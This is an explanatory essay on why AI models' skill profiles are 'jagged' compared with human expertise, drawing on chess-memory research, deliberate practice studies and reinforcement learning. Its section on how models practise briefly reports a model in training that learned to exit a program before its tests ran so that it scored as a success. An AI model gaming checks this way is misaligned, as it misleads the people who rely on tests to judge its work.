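# Why AI skill profiles differ from the structure of human expertise

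## What a skill profile is and how people and models are compared

A skill profile is the pattern of a person's or AI model's scores across many tasks. Psychologists have drawn up such profiles for people for over a century, and AI researchers now do the same for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who are very good at a demanding task can usually do simpler related tasks, but a model may fail the simpler tasks even when it manages the demanding one. Researchers call this jaggedness, meaning that a model's skill profile is uneven relative to what people find easy or hard.

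In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, a model from Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the spacing of the prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. By September, mathematicians had already seen enough for 25 Fields Medal winners to sign a declaration accepting that models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. Tao (2026) posted the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

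In the same month as the proof, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Several models from different companies get it wrong. Nobody would think to check whether Alpöge can count mugs, but it is worth checking with Claude. The study grouped its questions into sets of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. On the vision sets, the estimate for Claude Fable 5.2, the most reliable Claude model in the study, was 62%.

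Models still aren't worse than people at easy questions in general, but they make mistakes on different questions. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, while the people who checked one question from each set were right 91% of the time.

### Three questions about unevenness

People discussing uneven ability often treat three different questions as one. To separate the questions, suppose three people and a model take three tests, each scored out of 100.

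| | Counting objects | Arithmetic | Proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Ben | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Chloe | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Model | 50 | 70 | 90 |

The standard deviation is the usual measure of how uneven an individual's scores are. It is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, calculated by squaring each score's distance from the average, averaging the squares, and taking the square root. Ana's average is 70 and her standard deviation is about 16. The model's standard deviation is also about 16, so this measure doesn't distinguish between them.

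Correlation measures how strongly scores on two tests go together across individuals, on a scale from −1 to +1. A correlation of +1 means that one score rises with the other in a perfect straight line, 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that one score falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. Ana scores highest of the three people on every test and Chloe scores lowest, and the correlation between any two tests is +1, even though each person's own scores are very uneven. Scores on real mental tests are also positively correlated, but much more weakly. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and summarise it with a general factor.

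Correlating a model's scores with the human averages across tasks shows how far its pattern of strengths departs from the human pattern. The people in the table score highest on counting and lowest on proofs, the model does the reverse, and the correlation is −1.

Real data show a milder reversal. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 types of question by how often people got them right, and again by how often the models did. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest types for people and among the hardest for the models. Some of the reversal may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers wrote every question in the pool to make some model fail. A written question that a strong model still gets wrong is likely to be fiddly, and people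 make mistakes on those too. When one question asked for the capital letters in a sentence, three people out of four left a letter out or put an extra one in.

A profile's shape is also separate from its overall level, so a better model can have much the same relative strengths and weaknesses as a weaker one. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several AI systems. Their profiles differed in overall level but had broadly the same shape, with language and memory for facts near the top and planning near the bottom.

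All of these comparisons average over many questions, which hides unevenness between similar questions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* acknowledges that people are imperfect too, but argues that AI's failures are new because they are "local" (a model answers one prompt correctly and a very similar one wrongly) and "opaque" (users can't easily predict which).

### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

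In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to an adult's level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He argued that natural selection has worked on perception and movement for so long that people do these things without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. He guessed that abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old, and argued that it feels hard mostly because people are not yet good at it.

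This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested it and that it really describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. His argument has some merit, because researchers have nothing to do on problems that are easy for both people and machines, and few work on problems that are hopeless for both. The remaining problems therefore tend to make it look as if what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. A similar objection applies to the ranking of 19 question types, which also starts from tasks chosen because models failed them.

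Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the word "jagged" in September 2023, in a paper on an experiment with management consultants. They described a "jagged technological frontier" separating tasks that AI does easily from tasks that seem about as difficult but are beyond it. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" as his own coinage. His example was a model that could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase* that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied within three minutes to point out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

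Karpathy contrasted AI's jaggedness with human development. In a passage quoted in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026), he wrote that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. This could be true even of people whose adult scores are very uneven, as Ana's are. Later, in December 2025, Karpathy reproduced a drawing of human and AI intelligence as two spiky outlines in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025). He liked it for showing that human intelligence is jagged too, "in its own different way".

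### How models learn and how researchers test them

Karpathy's review also describes the stages of model training in order. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text or other data at very large scale. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, shows the principle on a small scale with the 15 puzzle, the game of sliding numbered tiles into order. Bhatia wrote solutions as sentences in a language of 17 symbols (one for each tile, one for the empty square and one for the full stop) and trained a language model on them. When such a model predicts the next symbol, it is in effect choosing the next move.

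Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then training on people's judgements of which answers are better. Karpathy describes both stages as short. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was the stage that grew in 2025. In this stage, the model tries a problem, and an automatic check rewards it if the answer is correct. Developers could run this stage for much longer, and they used computing power originally meant for pretraining. The method suits mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong and code can be tested. Metz reports that it works less well for creative writing or philosophy.

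Transfer occurs when training on one task improves performance on another. It is called near transfer if the tasks are alike, as when practice at adding two-digit numbers helps with three-digit ones, and far transfer if they are not, as it would be if the same practice helped with reading a map. A correlation between two skills doesn't establish transfer. People who add well may also read maps well because of a shared cause, such as schooling or health, in which case more practice at adding wouldn't improve their map-reading.

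Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is meant to reflect a broader ability, but it can be a poor measure of it. Karpathy lost trust in benchmarks during 2025 because a test with an automatic scoring rule is already almost a training exercise, and developers can build practice problems that closely resemble it. As a remedy, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) recommends rephrasing the questions or testing the model on similar but distinct ones.

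### The jaggedness index

In January 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a number for all this. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, begin by putting every task on one scale:

z = (model score − human mean) / human standard deviation

A z of +1 means that the model scored one human standard deviation above the human average on that task. Because a model can be enormously better than people at some things, the researchers clip z at a limit, for instance 3, so that anything above +3 counts as +3 and anything below −3 as −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped z values:

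J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z. J runs from 0 up to the clipping limit.

In the invented table, Ana is about 1.2 standard deviations above the human average on every test, so her J is 0. The model's J, with a limit of 3, is about 2.5. Their raw scores were equally spread out, but Ana's unevenness is shared by people in general, and J measures only departures from that shared pattern.

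Morris and colleagues worked a real example for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The mathematics test was AIME 2025, a contest paper of 15 problems. The human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.20, so z = +1.99. The visual test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. People averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, so z = −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z values, which gives 1.50. (The next Gemini generation came out lower, at 0.91.)

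The researchers give no figure for individual people to compare with the model's J of 1.50, but it is easy to estimate roughly how rare such a score would be. If scores follow a bell curve and the two tests have a correlation of 0.5 among people, about one person in 400 would show a gap as wide as the model's. With no correlation, it would be about one in 30. How unusual a given J is therefore depends on how closely human scores go together, so a model's J is hard to interpret without a human J for comparison.

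Full marks would give z = 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model that made no mistakes on either would still have a J of about 0.47. With clipping, a model at or beyond the upper limit on every task would have a J of 0, however much its unclipped scores varied. Morris and colleagues call this limit "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to a human landmark such as the 99th percentile.

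They also concede that jaggedness is "inherently anthropocentric", because a model is jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from those of humans, and nothing makes the human pattern the natural one. They acknowledge too that nobody is equally good at everything, which is why the formula uses the average of a group.

### Which people, and which tasks

The comparison depends a good deal on which group of people is used. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* defines the frontier relative to "human performance" without specifying whose. According to OODA Loop's *On Jagged AGI*, there is no agreement on whether "human-level" AI should mean the level of an expert or of an average person. Morris and colleagues allow either baseline, and their own example uses both, with an expert average for mathematics and a general one for the puzzles.

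The mixed baseline probably makes Gemini 2.5 Pro look smoother than either consistent baseline would. If average adults were the baseline for both mathematics and grid puzzles, the model's z for mathematics would reach the limit of 3, because most adults would solve few AIME problems or none, and J would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0. If experts were the baseline for both, the model's z for grid puzzles would fall below −1.02, because people who are very good at these puzzles score higher than the general sample and probably differ less among themselves. J would rise in that case too.

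J also depends on the list of tasks. Morris and colleagues describe lists based on cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, on practical skills such as writing and coding, and on what people use models for. The same model would have a different J on a list heavy in mathematics and programming than on a list heavy in pictures.

Changing the baseline can reverse how a profile looks even when J stays the same. For example, a human specialist might score far above ordinary adults on one of ten tasks and average on the other nine. With z limited to 3 in either direction, that gives one z of +3 and nine of 0, and J is 0.9. Compared with experts in each task's field, the same person is average on one task and far below on the other nine, which gives one z of 0 and nine of −3. J is still 0.9, but the profile now shows nine large weaknesses instead of one large strength.

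## Chess masters and language models that play chess

Psychologists have studied chess players more closely than almost any other kind of specialist, partly because chess has a precise measure of skill. A player's Elo rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the gap between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

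A win counts as 1 point and a draw as 0.5. Two equally rated players can each expect 0.5 points a game, and a player rated 400 points higher than the opponent can expect about 0.91. The US federation awards the title of master at a rating of 2200.

### What masters remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they looked for the best move. According to *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*, grandmasters mentioned about as many moves as weaker players but found better ones sooner. De Groot saw a clearer difference when he tested memory. He showed players a position from a real game for five seconds or less, then asked them to set it up again. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares.

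Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Their middle-game positions had 24 to 26 pieces. After five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. The master did worse than de Groot's masters, probably because some positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions from a puzzle book, he got 81% of the pieces right, compared with 62% on the first set.

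Some of the boards had the pieces from a real position on random squares. The master's advantage disappeared on these boards, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, later read the averages off the published graph: about three pieces for the beginner, two and a half for the club player and two for the master.

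Stronger chess players have a small advantage in remembering scrambled boards. Gobet and Simon put together 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest group remembered more pieces from scrambled boards than the weakest group did. The exception was the 1973 experiment, which textbooks took to mean that experts have no advantage on scrambled material. With only one master and a handful of scrambled boards, that experiment could easily have missed a small advantage. Players rated 400 points higher remembered about five more pieces from real positions and about one more from scrambled ones.

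Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a similar result outside chess. They collected 55 experiments, including some with musicians who saw shuffled notes and programmers who saw shuffled lines of code, and experts recalled more than novices in 49 of them. The correlation between expertise and recall averaged 0.41 in the experiments with enough data to calculate it, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that probably went unpublished.

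### How chunks work

Chase and Simon explained the master's memory by chunks, which are familiar patterns that a player stores and handles as single units. A common example is a king that has castled behind a row of pawns. The process has three steps:

1. Over years of play and study, the master stores a large number of these patterns in long-term memory.
2. When he glances at a board, he recognises some of them. His short-term memory has room for only a few items, like everyone else's, but each item can now be a label for a whole pattern.
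3. To rebuild the position, he takes each label in turn and retrieves the pieces that belong to it.

A beginner has few stored patterns, so a label often stands for just one or two pieces.

The timing of the players' placements supports this. They put pieces down in quick bursts, separated by pauses of more than two seconds. Pieces within a burst often defended each other, stood side by side or had the same colour, while pieces on either side of a pause were related in these ways only about as often as expected by chance. The master's first burst on a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Over three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types.

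The master recalled more chunks than the beginner, 7.7 per middle-game position compared with 5.3. This didn't fit the assumption that everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of items, which implies that the master should have had larger chunks but no more of them. Chase and Simon suggested that he might group chunks into larger structures, or fill in some of the board from his knowledge of where pieces usually stand.

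Chunking explains the small advantage experts have on scrambled boards. A few familiar patterns turn up by chance even when the pieces are on random squares, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them. Gobet and Simon reproduced this effect in a computer simulation that had learned chunks from real games. Sala and Gobet argue that the effect counts against theories in which an expert takes in the position as a whole, because a scrambled board has no meaningful whole to take in.

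Expertise is narrow even within chess, as we would expect if it consists largely of stored patterns. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reviews work by Bilalić and colleagues, who tested players on positions from openings they specialised in and from openings they didn't play. The players did about one standard deviation better on their own openings, so by that measure grandmasters play like masters in openings they don't play.

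### The student who remembered 80 digits

Nobody tested the chess masters before they became masters, so they may have had unusual memories all along. In *Skilled Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1980) avoided this problem by training someone from the start. Their subject, S.F., had an average memory, and his intelligence was average for a college student. Ericsson later identified him in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as Steve Faloon, a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate.

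An experimenter read S.F. random digits at one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them right and one digit shorter if he got them wrong. He started at about seven digits, as most people do. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped, and he first reported using a memory aid.

S.F. was a good long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. Some groups didn't work as times, so he later added ages and dates. He remembered 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6, and 1943 as a year near the end of the Second World War. After about two years and more than 250 hours of practice, he could repeat about 80 digits. Another student who never found such a system hardly improved and gave up after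 a couple of weeks.

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), an earlier report on S.F., concluded that memory performance with practice has "seemingly no limit". This is true only of the material a person practises. When Chase and Ericsson tested S.F. on random consonants, he could still remember only about seven. He had learned to store digits in long-term memory by linking them to things he already knew, such as running times, which did not help him with consonants.

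Human expertise is therefore much narrower than it looks. Experts can usually do the simpler things around their specialty, but they learned those separately. S.F. could talk, read and count before he learned to remember 80 digits, and so could Chase and Simon's master before he learned chess.

It is less clear whether chess masters also start with better general abilities than other people. In 1996 Gobet and Simon concluded from a few studies that they don't. Sala and Gobet (2017) had more data, and reported in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of general ability, and that stronger players tend to score higher. They think this is mostly because able people take up chess and do well at it, as there is little evidence that chess lessons improve general ability.

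### Language models at the board

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) explains that until September 2023, a machine-learning system could play well only if its designers built in the board, the pieces and the aim of the game. Then OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that played well when given the written record of a game and left to predict what came next. One early tester had it play 150 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and estimated its rating at about 1800, roughly the level of Chase and Simon's club player. About 99.7% of its moves were legal.

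Many later models played much worse. In November 2024, a blogger called Dynomight had a range of language models play against Stockfish on easy settings. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that the one surprise was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which could still play decently against Stockfish.

A year later, *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that chose its moves at random. On each turn, a model could view the board, get a list of legal moves or make a move. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, won 45% of their games on average, compared with 0.7% for other models.

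Most of the other models' games (72%) ended because the model didn't follow the instructions for making a move, which is arguably not a chess mistake. But GPT-4o followed the instructions in every game and still drew 90% of them. Its games lasted an average of 195 half-moves, close to the limit of 200. It could keep making legal moves for a long time but could rarely checkmate an opponent that wasn't trying to win.

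OpenAI's o3 did best, winning all its games at medium reasoning effort. Kolasani and colleagues also played o3, at low effort, against a chess engine of adjustable strength and estimated o3's rating at 758, which they describe as only slightly above average. A player rated 758 could expect to score well under 1% against one rated 1800. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, though, because the 2023 model had the full record of each game to continue, while Kolasani and colleagues gave their models no record of earlier moves.

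### Where the skill came from

Karpathy attributes an earlier jump in chess ability, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to added training data, though many people took it for general progress. In a 2026 interview (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*), he said that "a huge amount of chess data made it into the pre-training set" because someone at OpenAI decided to add it. He said users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing".

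Karpathy helped found OpenAI, but his account is second-hand, because he said he had seen this on the internet. OpenAI's researchers had already confirmed part of it in a December 2023 paper on another subject, which reported that GPT-4's pretraining data included records of chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. The paper does not establish that these games caused the improvement.

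*A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024) describes language models trained from scratch on chess games. One had 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny for a language model. Within a day it played at a rating of 1300, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. One model reached 1500 after a few more days. So a model can learn to play decent chess just by predicting the next move in a large number of written games.

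Other evidence suggests that a model's chess skill depends on more than the chess data it was trained on. GPT-4 had chess games in its training data, but people who compared it with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in 2023 found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played much better. The way people ask for a move also makes a large difference. Dynomight later got far better play from chat models, without training them further, by showing them three examples and having them write out the whole game so far before each move.

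Reasoning effort also affects how well a model plays. In Kolasani and colleagues' games, OpenAI's o4-mini made a serious blunder on 11.2% of its turns at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort. Karpathy's explanation probably accounts for why some language models can play at all, but their skill also depends on how people prompt them and how long they work on each move.

### Rules, board and explanation

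A chess master knows the rules perfectly and would almost never try an illegal move. Language models often do, especially when they have to work out the legal moves for themselves. The results in *ChessArena* (2025) include the following:

| Model | List of legal moves? | Answers in the wrong format | Illegal moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | No | 16.9% | 8.7% |
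| Qwen3-8B-Chess | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | No | 0% | 30.7% |
| o3 | No | 51.1% | 1.6% |

If 8.7% of moves are illegal and the errors are independent, only about one 40-move game in 40 will have no illegal moves. At the chess-only model's rate of 0.2%, about nine games in ten would have none. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model with extra chess training, ranked fifth when given a list of legal moves and 28th without one. It seems to have learned how to choose a good move from the legal ones better than it learned which moves are legal.

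About half of o3's answers were in the wrong format, though it rarely chose an illegal move. It still ranked above every other language model. Maia-1100, a program that imitates human players rated around 1100, ranked first.

Models can also miss that a position is impossible. In one test from *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a white pawn stood on the first rank. White's pawns start on the second rank and only move forward, so this can't happen in a real game. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position and gave the correct reason. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat all evaluated the position without noting the problem, and DeepSeek said White was winning.

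Stockfish also gave the position a score, and it plays far better than any human, so failing to object doesn't show that a player is weak. The test also asked for numerical estimates, which may have made the models less likely to object. Still, a human player would probably notice the problem. Chase and Simon's master complained afterwards that some positions looked "unreasonable", even though they came from real games.

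*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested chess understanding more broadly, with 3,500 questions at five levels. The levels follow the order in which people usually learn: the rules, common patterns such as pins and forks, short tactics, judging who is ahead, and explaining a position. At the last level, a model had to choose which of several plausible comments best described a position. Models showed persistent weaknesses at all five levels, whereas a person who had trouble with the first would be unlikely to reach the fifth. These benchmarks all date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

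Masters can't fully explain their play either. De Groot's players could talk through the moves they were considering, but Chase and Simon thought that masters recognise patterns too fast to describe the process accurately, so they timed a master's hand movements instead of asking him to explain. Masters can still give pupils useful reasons for a move, and many earn a living as coaches. None of the benchmarks measured whether people play better after lessons from a model.

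In a language model, the ability to play chess can be entirely separate from the ability to explain it. The chess-only model has a rating of about 1500 but can't tell a beginner how a knight moves, because its training data contained no sentences. Any person with that rating could explain the move, because they learned the rules in a language they already spoke.

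## Practice with feedback: violinists and models trained on checkable problems

Steve Faloon's memory for digits grew more than tenfold with practice, and Ericsson, who had helped train him, wondered whether people outside the laboratory ever improved that much. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) traces the idea of deliberate practice to this question. Deliberate practice is practice designed to improve a specific part of performance, with feedback and repetition.

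People who merely do something for years can stop improving long before they reach their limit. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) cites a study of typesetters who had been in the trade for around ten years. When a bonus scheme began to reward better work, their performance rose by between 58% and 97% over 20 weeks.

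### The Berlin violinists

Ericsson and his colleagues recruited 30 student violinists at a music academy in West Berlin. The professors thought ten of them could have careers as international soloists. Another ten were good violinists from the same department, and the last ten came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and mostly trained teachers. The students were about 23 years old on average and had started the violin at about eight.

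The violinists rated activities by how much each helped a player improve, and they rated practising alone highest. They also kept a diary for a week and estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they started.

| Group | Hours of practice alone per week (diary) | Total hours by age 18 (recalled) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best violinists | about 24 | 7,410 |
| Good violinists | about 24 | 5,301 |
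| Future teachers | about 9 | 3,420 |

The best group of violinists had averaged about 10,000 hours of practice by early adulthood, though about half of them hadn't reached that figure by age 20. Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* turned this average into a popular rule that anyone needs 10,000 hours to become an expert.

The 1993 paper drew a very strong conclusion from these figures. It attributed differences between performers, even elite ones, largely to how much they had practised. Apart from height in sport and a person's general level of activity and emotionality, it held that inherited characteristics had little direct influence. In its account, inborn talent might lead a child to start early, but the child's skill would then come from hours of practice.

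The diaries support only part of this. They show that the future teachers practised less than the others, but the best and the good violinists were practising the same amount at the time of the study. The evidence that the best had practised more in earlier years comes from what people in their twenties remembered about their childhoods.

### How much practice explains

In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of practice and performance, with about 11,000 participants. They reported the share of variance in performance that practice explained, which is the square of the correlation between the two. This share can range from 0%, where hours of practice are no help in predicting performance, to 100%, where they predict it exactly.

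| Field | Share of variance explained | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games | 26% | 0.51 |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | less than 1% | below 0.1 |

A later correction changed these figures slightly. The shares for games, music and sports are substantial by the standards of psychology, but far too small to justify the word "largely".

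The percentages describe differences between people, not how much any one person gains by practising. If every violinist in a study had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain 0% of the variance in their skill, although none of them could have played a concerto without it. Errors in people's memory of their hours also lower the percentages. Measurement probably contributes to the low figure for professions too, since an insurance agent's performance is much harder to score than a chess player's, and it is harder to say which of the agent's working hours were practice.

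The meta-analysis also found that practice explained more when the activity was predictable. The share was 24% for highly predictable activities such as running and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. Practice seems to matter most when the task stays the same from one attempt to the next.

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the 1993 violinist study with three groups of 13. This time the study was double-blind, so expectations about a group could not affect the estimates. The less accomplished violinists had practised for about 6,000 hours by the age of 20. The good and the best violinists had both practised for about 11,000 hours, so the replication did not find the 1993 difference between those two groups, which had depended on memory. Practice still explained about a quarter of the variance in skill.

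In reply, Ericsson and Harwell objected that many of the 88 studies had counted activities other than deliberate practice, which they define as practice done alone under the direction of a qualified teacher. When they reanalysed the studies they thought came closest to this definition, the share of variance rose to 29%, or 61% after correcting for measurement error.

It is reasonable to test a theory on what it is about, but the definition of deliberate practice seems to have narrowed since 1993. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, quote the original paper's description of activities "specially designed to improve the current level of performance" and note that it measured them as solitary practice. Macnamara and Maitra had also tested the narrower definition directly. They found that teacher-designed practice explained no more of the variance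 than solitary practice, and that the violinists thought it less relevant to their improvement. These results are a fairly serious problem for the reply, at least in the case of violinists.

A review by Arne Güllich and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, raises a different doubt, about whether early specialisation helps. The review covered nearly 35,000 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, leading chess players and composers. The best young performers and the best adults were mostly different people. About 90% of the world's top ten youth chess players never became top-ten adults. Outstanding children had usually practised one discipline intensively and progressed fast. Compared with people just below them, world-class adults had practised their main discipline less in their early years, practised other disciplines more, and improved more gradually.

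A comparison confined to people at the top can make practice look harmful even if it helps everyone, because anyone who reaches world class after relatively little early practice must have had other advantages, perhaps talent or good coaching. The adults in the review had still practised their own discipline a great deal by the time they peaked. Human expertise therefore needs long practice in one field, but hours of practice are a poor guide to who will be best.

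### How a model practises

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is the nearest thing in AI to deliberate practice. It is a loop with three steps:

1. **Attempt.** The model gets a problem and writes several solutions, which differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
2. **Check.** A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A correct attempt scores 1 and an incorrect one 0.
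3. **Update.** Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the words in the better attempts become more probable and the words in the worse ones less so. Then the loop starts again with another problem.

In a widely used version from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

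Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Training therefore reinforces each of the rare successes more strongly than it discourages each of the common failures.

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It learns most from problems it solves about half the time.

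Daya Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek described one training run in *Nature* in 2025. They started from a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and had the model attempt each problem 16 times. Its score on a 2024 paper from AIME, the contest series Morris and colleagues used, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had shown the model how to work through a problem at length, but as training went on, its answers grew longer and it went back to check its own steps more often.

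### A teacher and an automatic check

Both kinds of practice work best on tasks at the edge of the learner's ability. A good teacher gives a pupil pieces that are slightly too hard. Laboratories can do something similar by discarding the problems that a model always or never solves, though this only sorts problems by difficulty and doesn't diagnose what the model is getting wrong.

The model gets much poorer feedback than the violinist. A violin teacher can hear that one note was flat and see that the position of the left hand caused it. An automatic check usually gives a single score for an attempt that may run to thousands of words, and the training update then applies to all of them. If the model made a mistake halfway through and reached the right answer by luck, training reinforces the mistake along with everything else. In an October 2025 interview, Karpathy compared this to sucking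 supervision through a straw.

The check also rewards any solution that passes, even one that doesn't solve the problem. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to make a program quit before all the tests had run, in a way that registered as success. A violinist would find it hard to fool a teacher about whether she can play a piece.

Models make up for poor feedback with far more repetition than violinists could manage or need. The DeepSeek run involved about five million attempts. At ten minutes each, these would take a person more than 800,000 hours, about 80 times as long as the best violinists had practised.

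The difference in available practice time probably matters most for skill profiles. At the Berlin students' recorded 24 hours a week, 10,000 hours of practice takes about eight years. Reaching that level in violin, chess and mathematics would take one person about 24 years, and they would be competing with people who had chosen only one. People therefore have to specialise, and a specialist's profile has one or two high peaks.

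A laboratory doesn't face this choice in the same way, because it can mix mathematics, programming and science problems in one training run, make thousands of attempts at once, and put the resulting skills into a single model. It still has to pay for computing power and build the exercises, but its main constraint is that every exercise needs a way to check the answer. A music teacher, by contrast, can judge a pupil's phrasing without being able to write down a rule for it.

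Teachers and laboratories also choose exercises with different aims. A teacher chooses them for one pupil, usually to fix a weakness, while a laboratory chooses them for a product with very many users and has good reason to prefer problems that are easy to check and skills that customers will pay for. If the laboratory doesn't notice a weakness, or can't think of a way to check the skill involved, the model may never practise that skill.

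### Do models peak where answers can be checked?

In *Verifiability* (2025), Karpathy turned this into a general hypothesis. He argued that a model can practise a task if it can start a new attempt, make many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. Models should improve quickly at such tasks, possibly beyond the best human experts. They should lag on other tasks, where they have to rely on imitation or on skills carried over from elsewhere. His examples of lagging tasks included creative and strategic work, and work that combines knowledge of the world with context and common sense.

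Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently coinciding with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which companies trained heavily with reinforcement learning. But the benchmarks behind these measures lean towards programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The results fit the hypothesis in showing fast progress where answers can be checked, but they don't show that progress was slower elsewhere, which the hypothesis also predicts.

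Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, points to AI's huge gains in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity over the past year, while lawyers, architects and salespeople use AI without any sign that it is about to transform their professions. He attributes this difference to the "sim-to-real gap", a robotics term for how much worse a robot trained in simulation performs in the real world. The robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, collecting years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot could then walk without further adjustment. The same strategy works less well for many other tasks.

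Lee's idea improves on a simple division between checkable and uncheckable tasks. A practice program runs in much the same way as a real one, so a model that learns to fix practice programs can fix real ones. But a simulated customer may be easy to score and still behave nothing like a real customer. Lee's evidence is weaker than his explanation, because professions can be slow to adopt a tool for reasons that have little to do with its abilities, such as regulation or habit.

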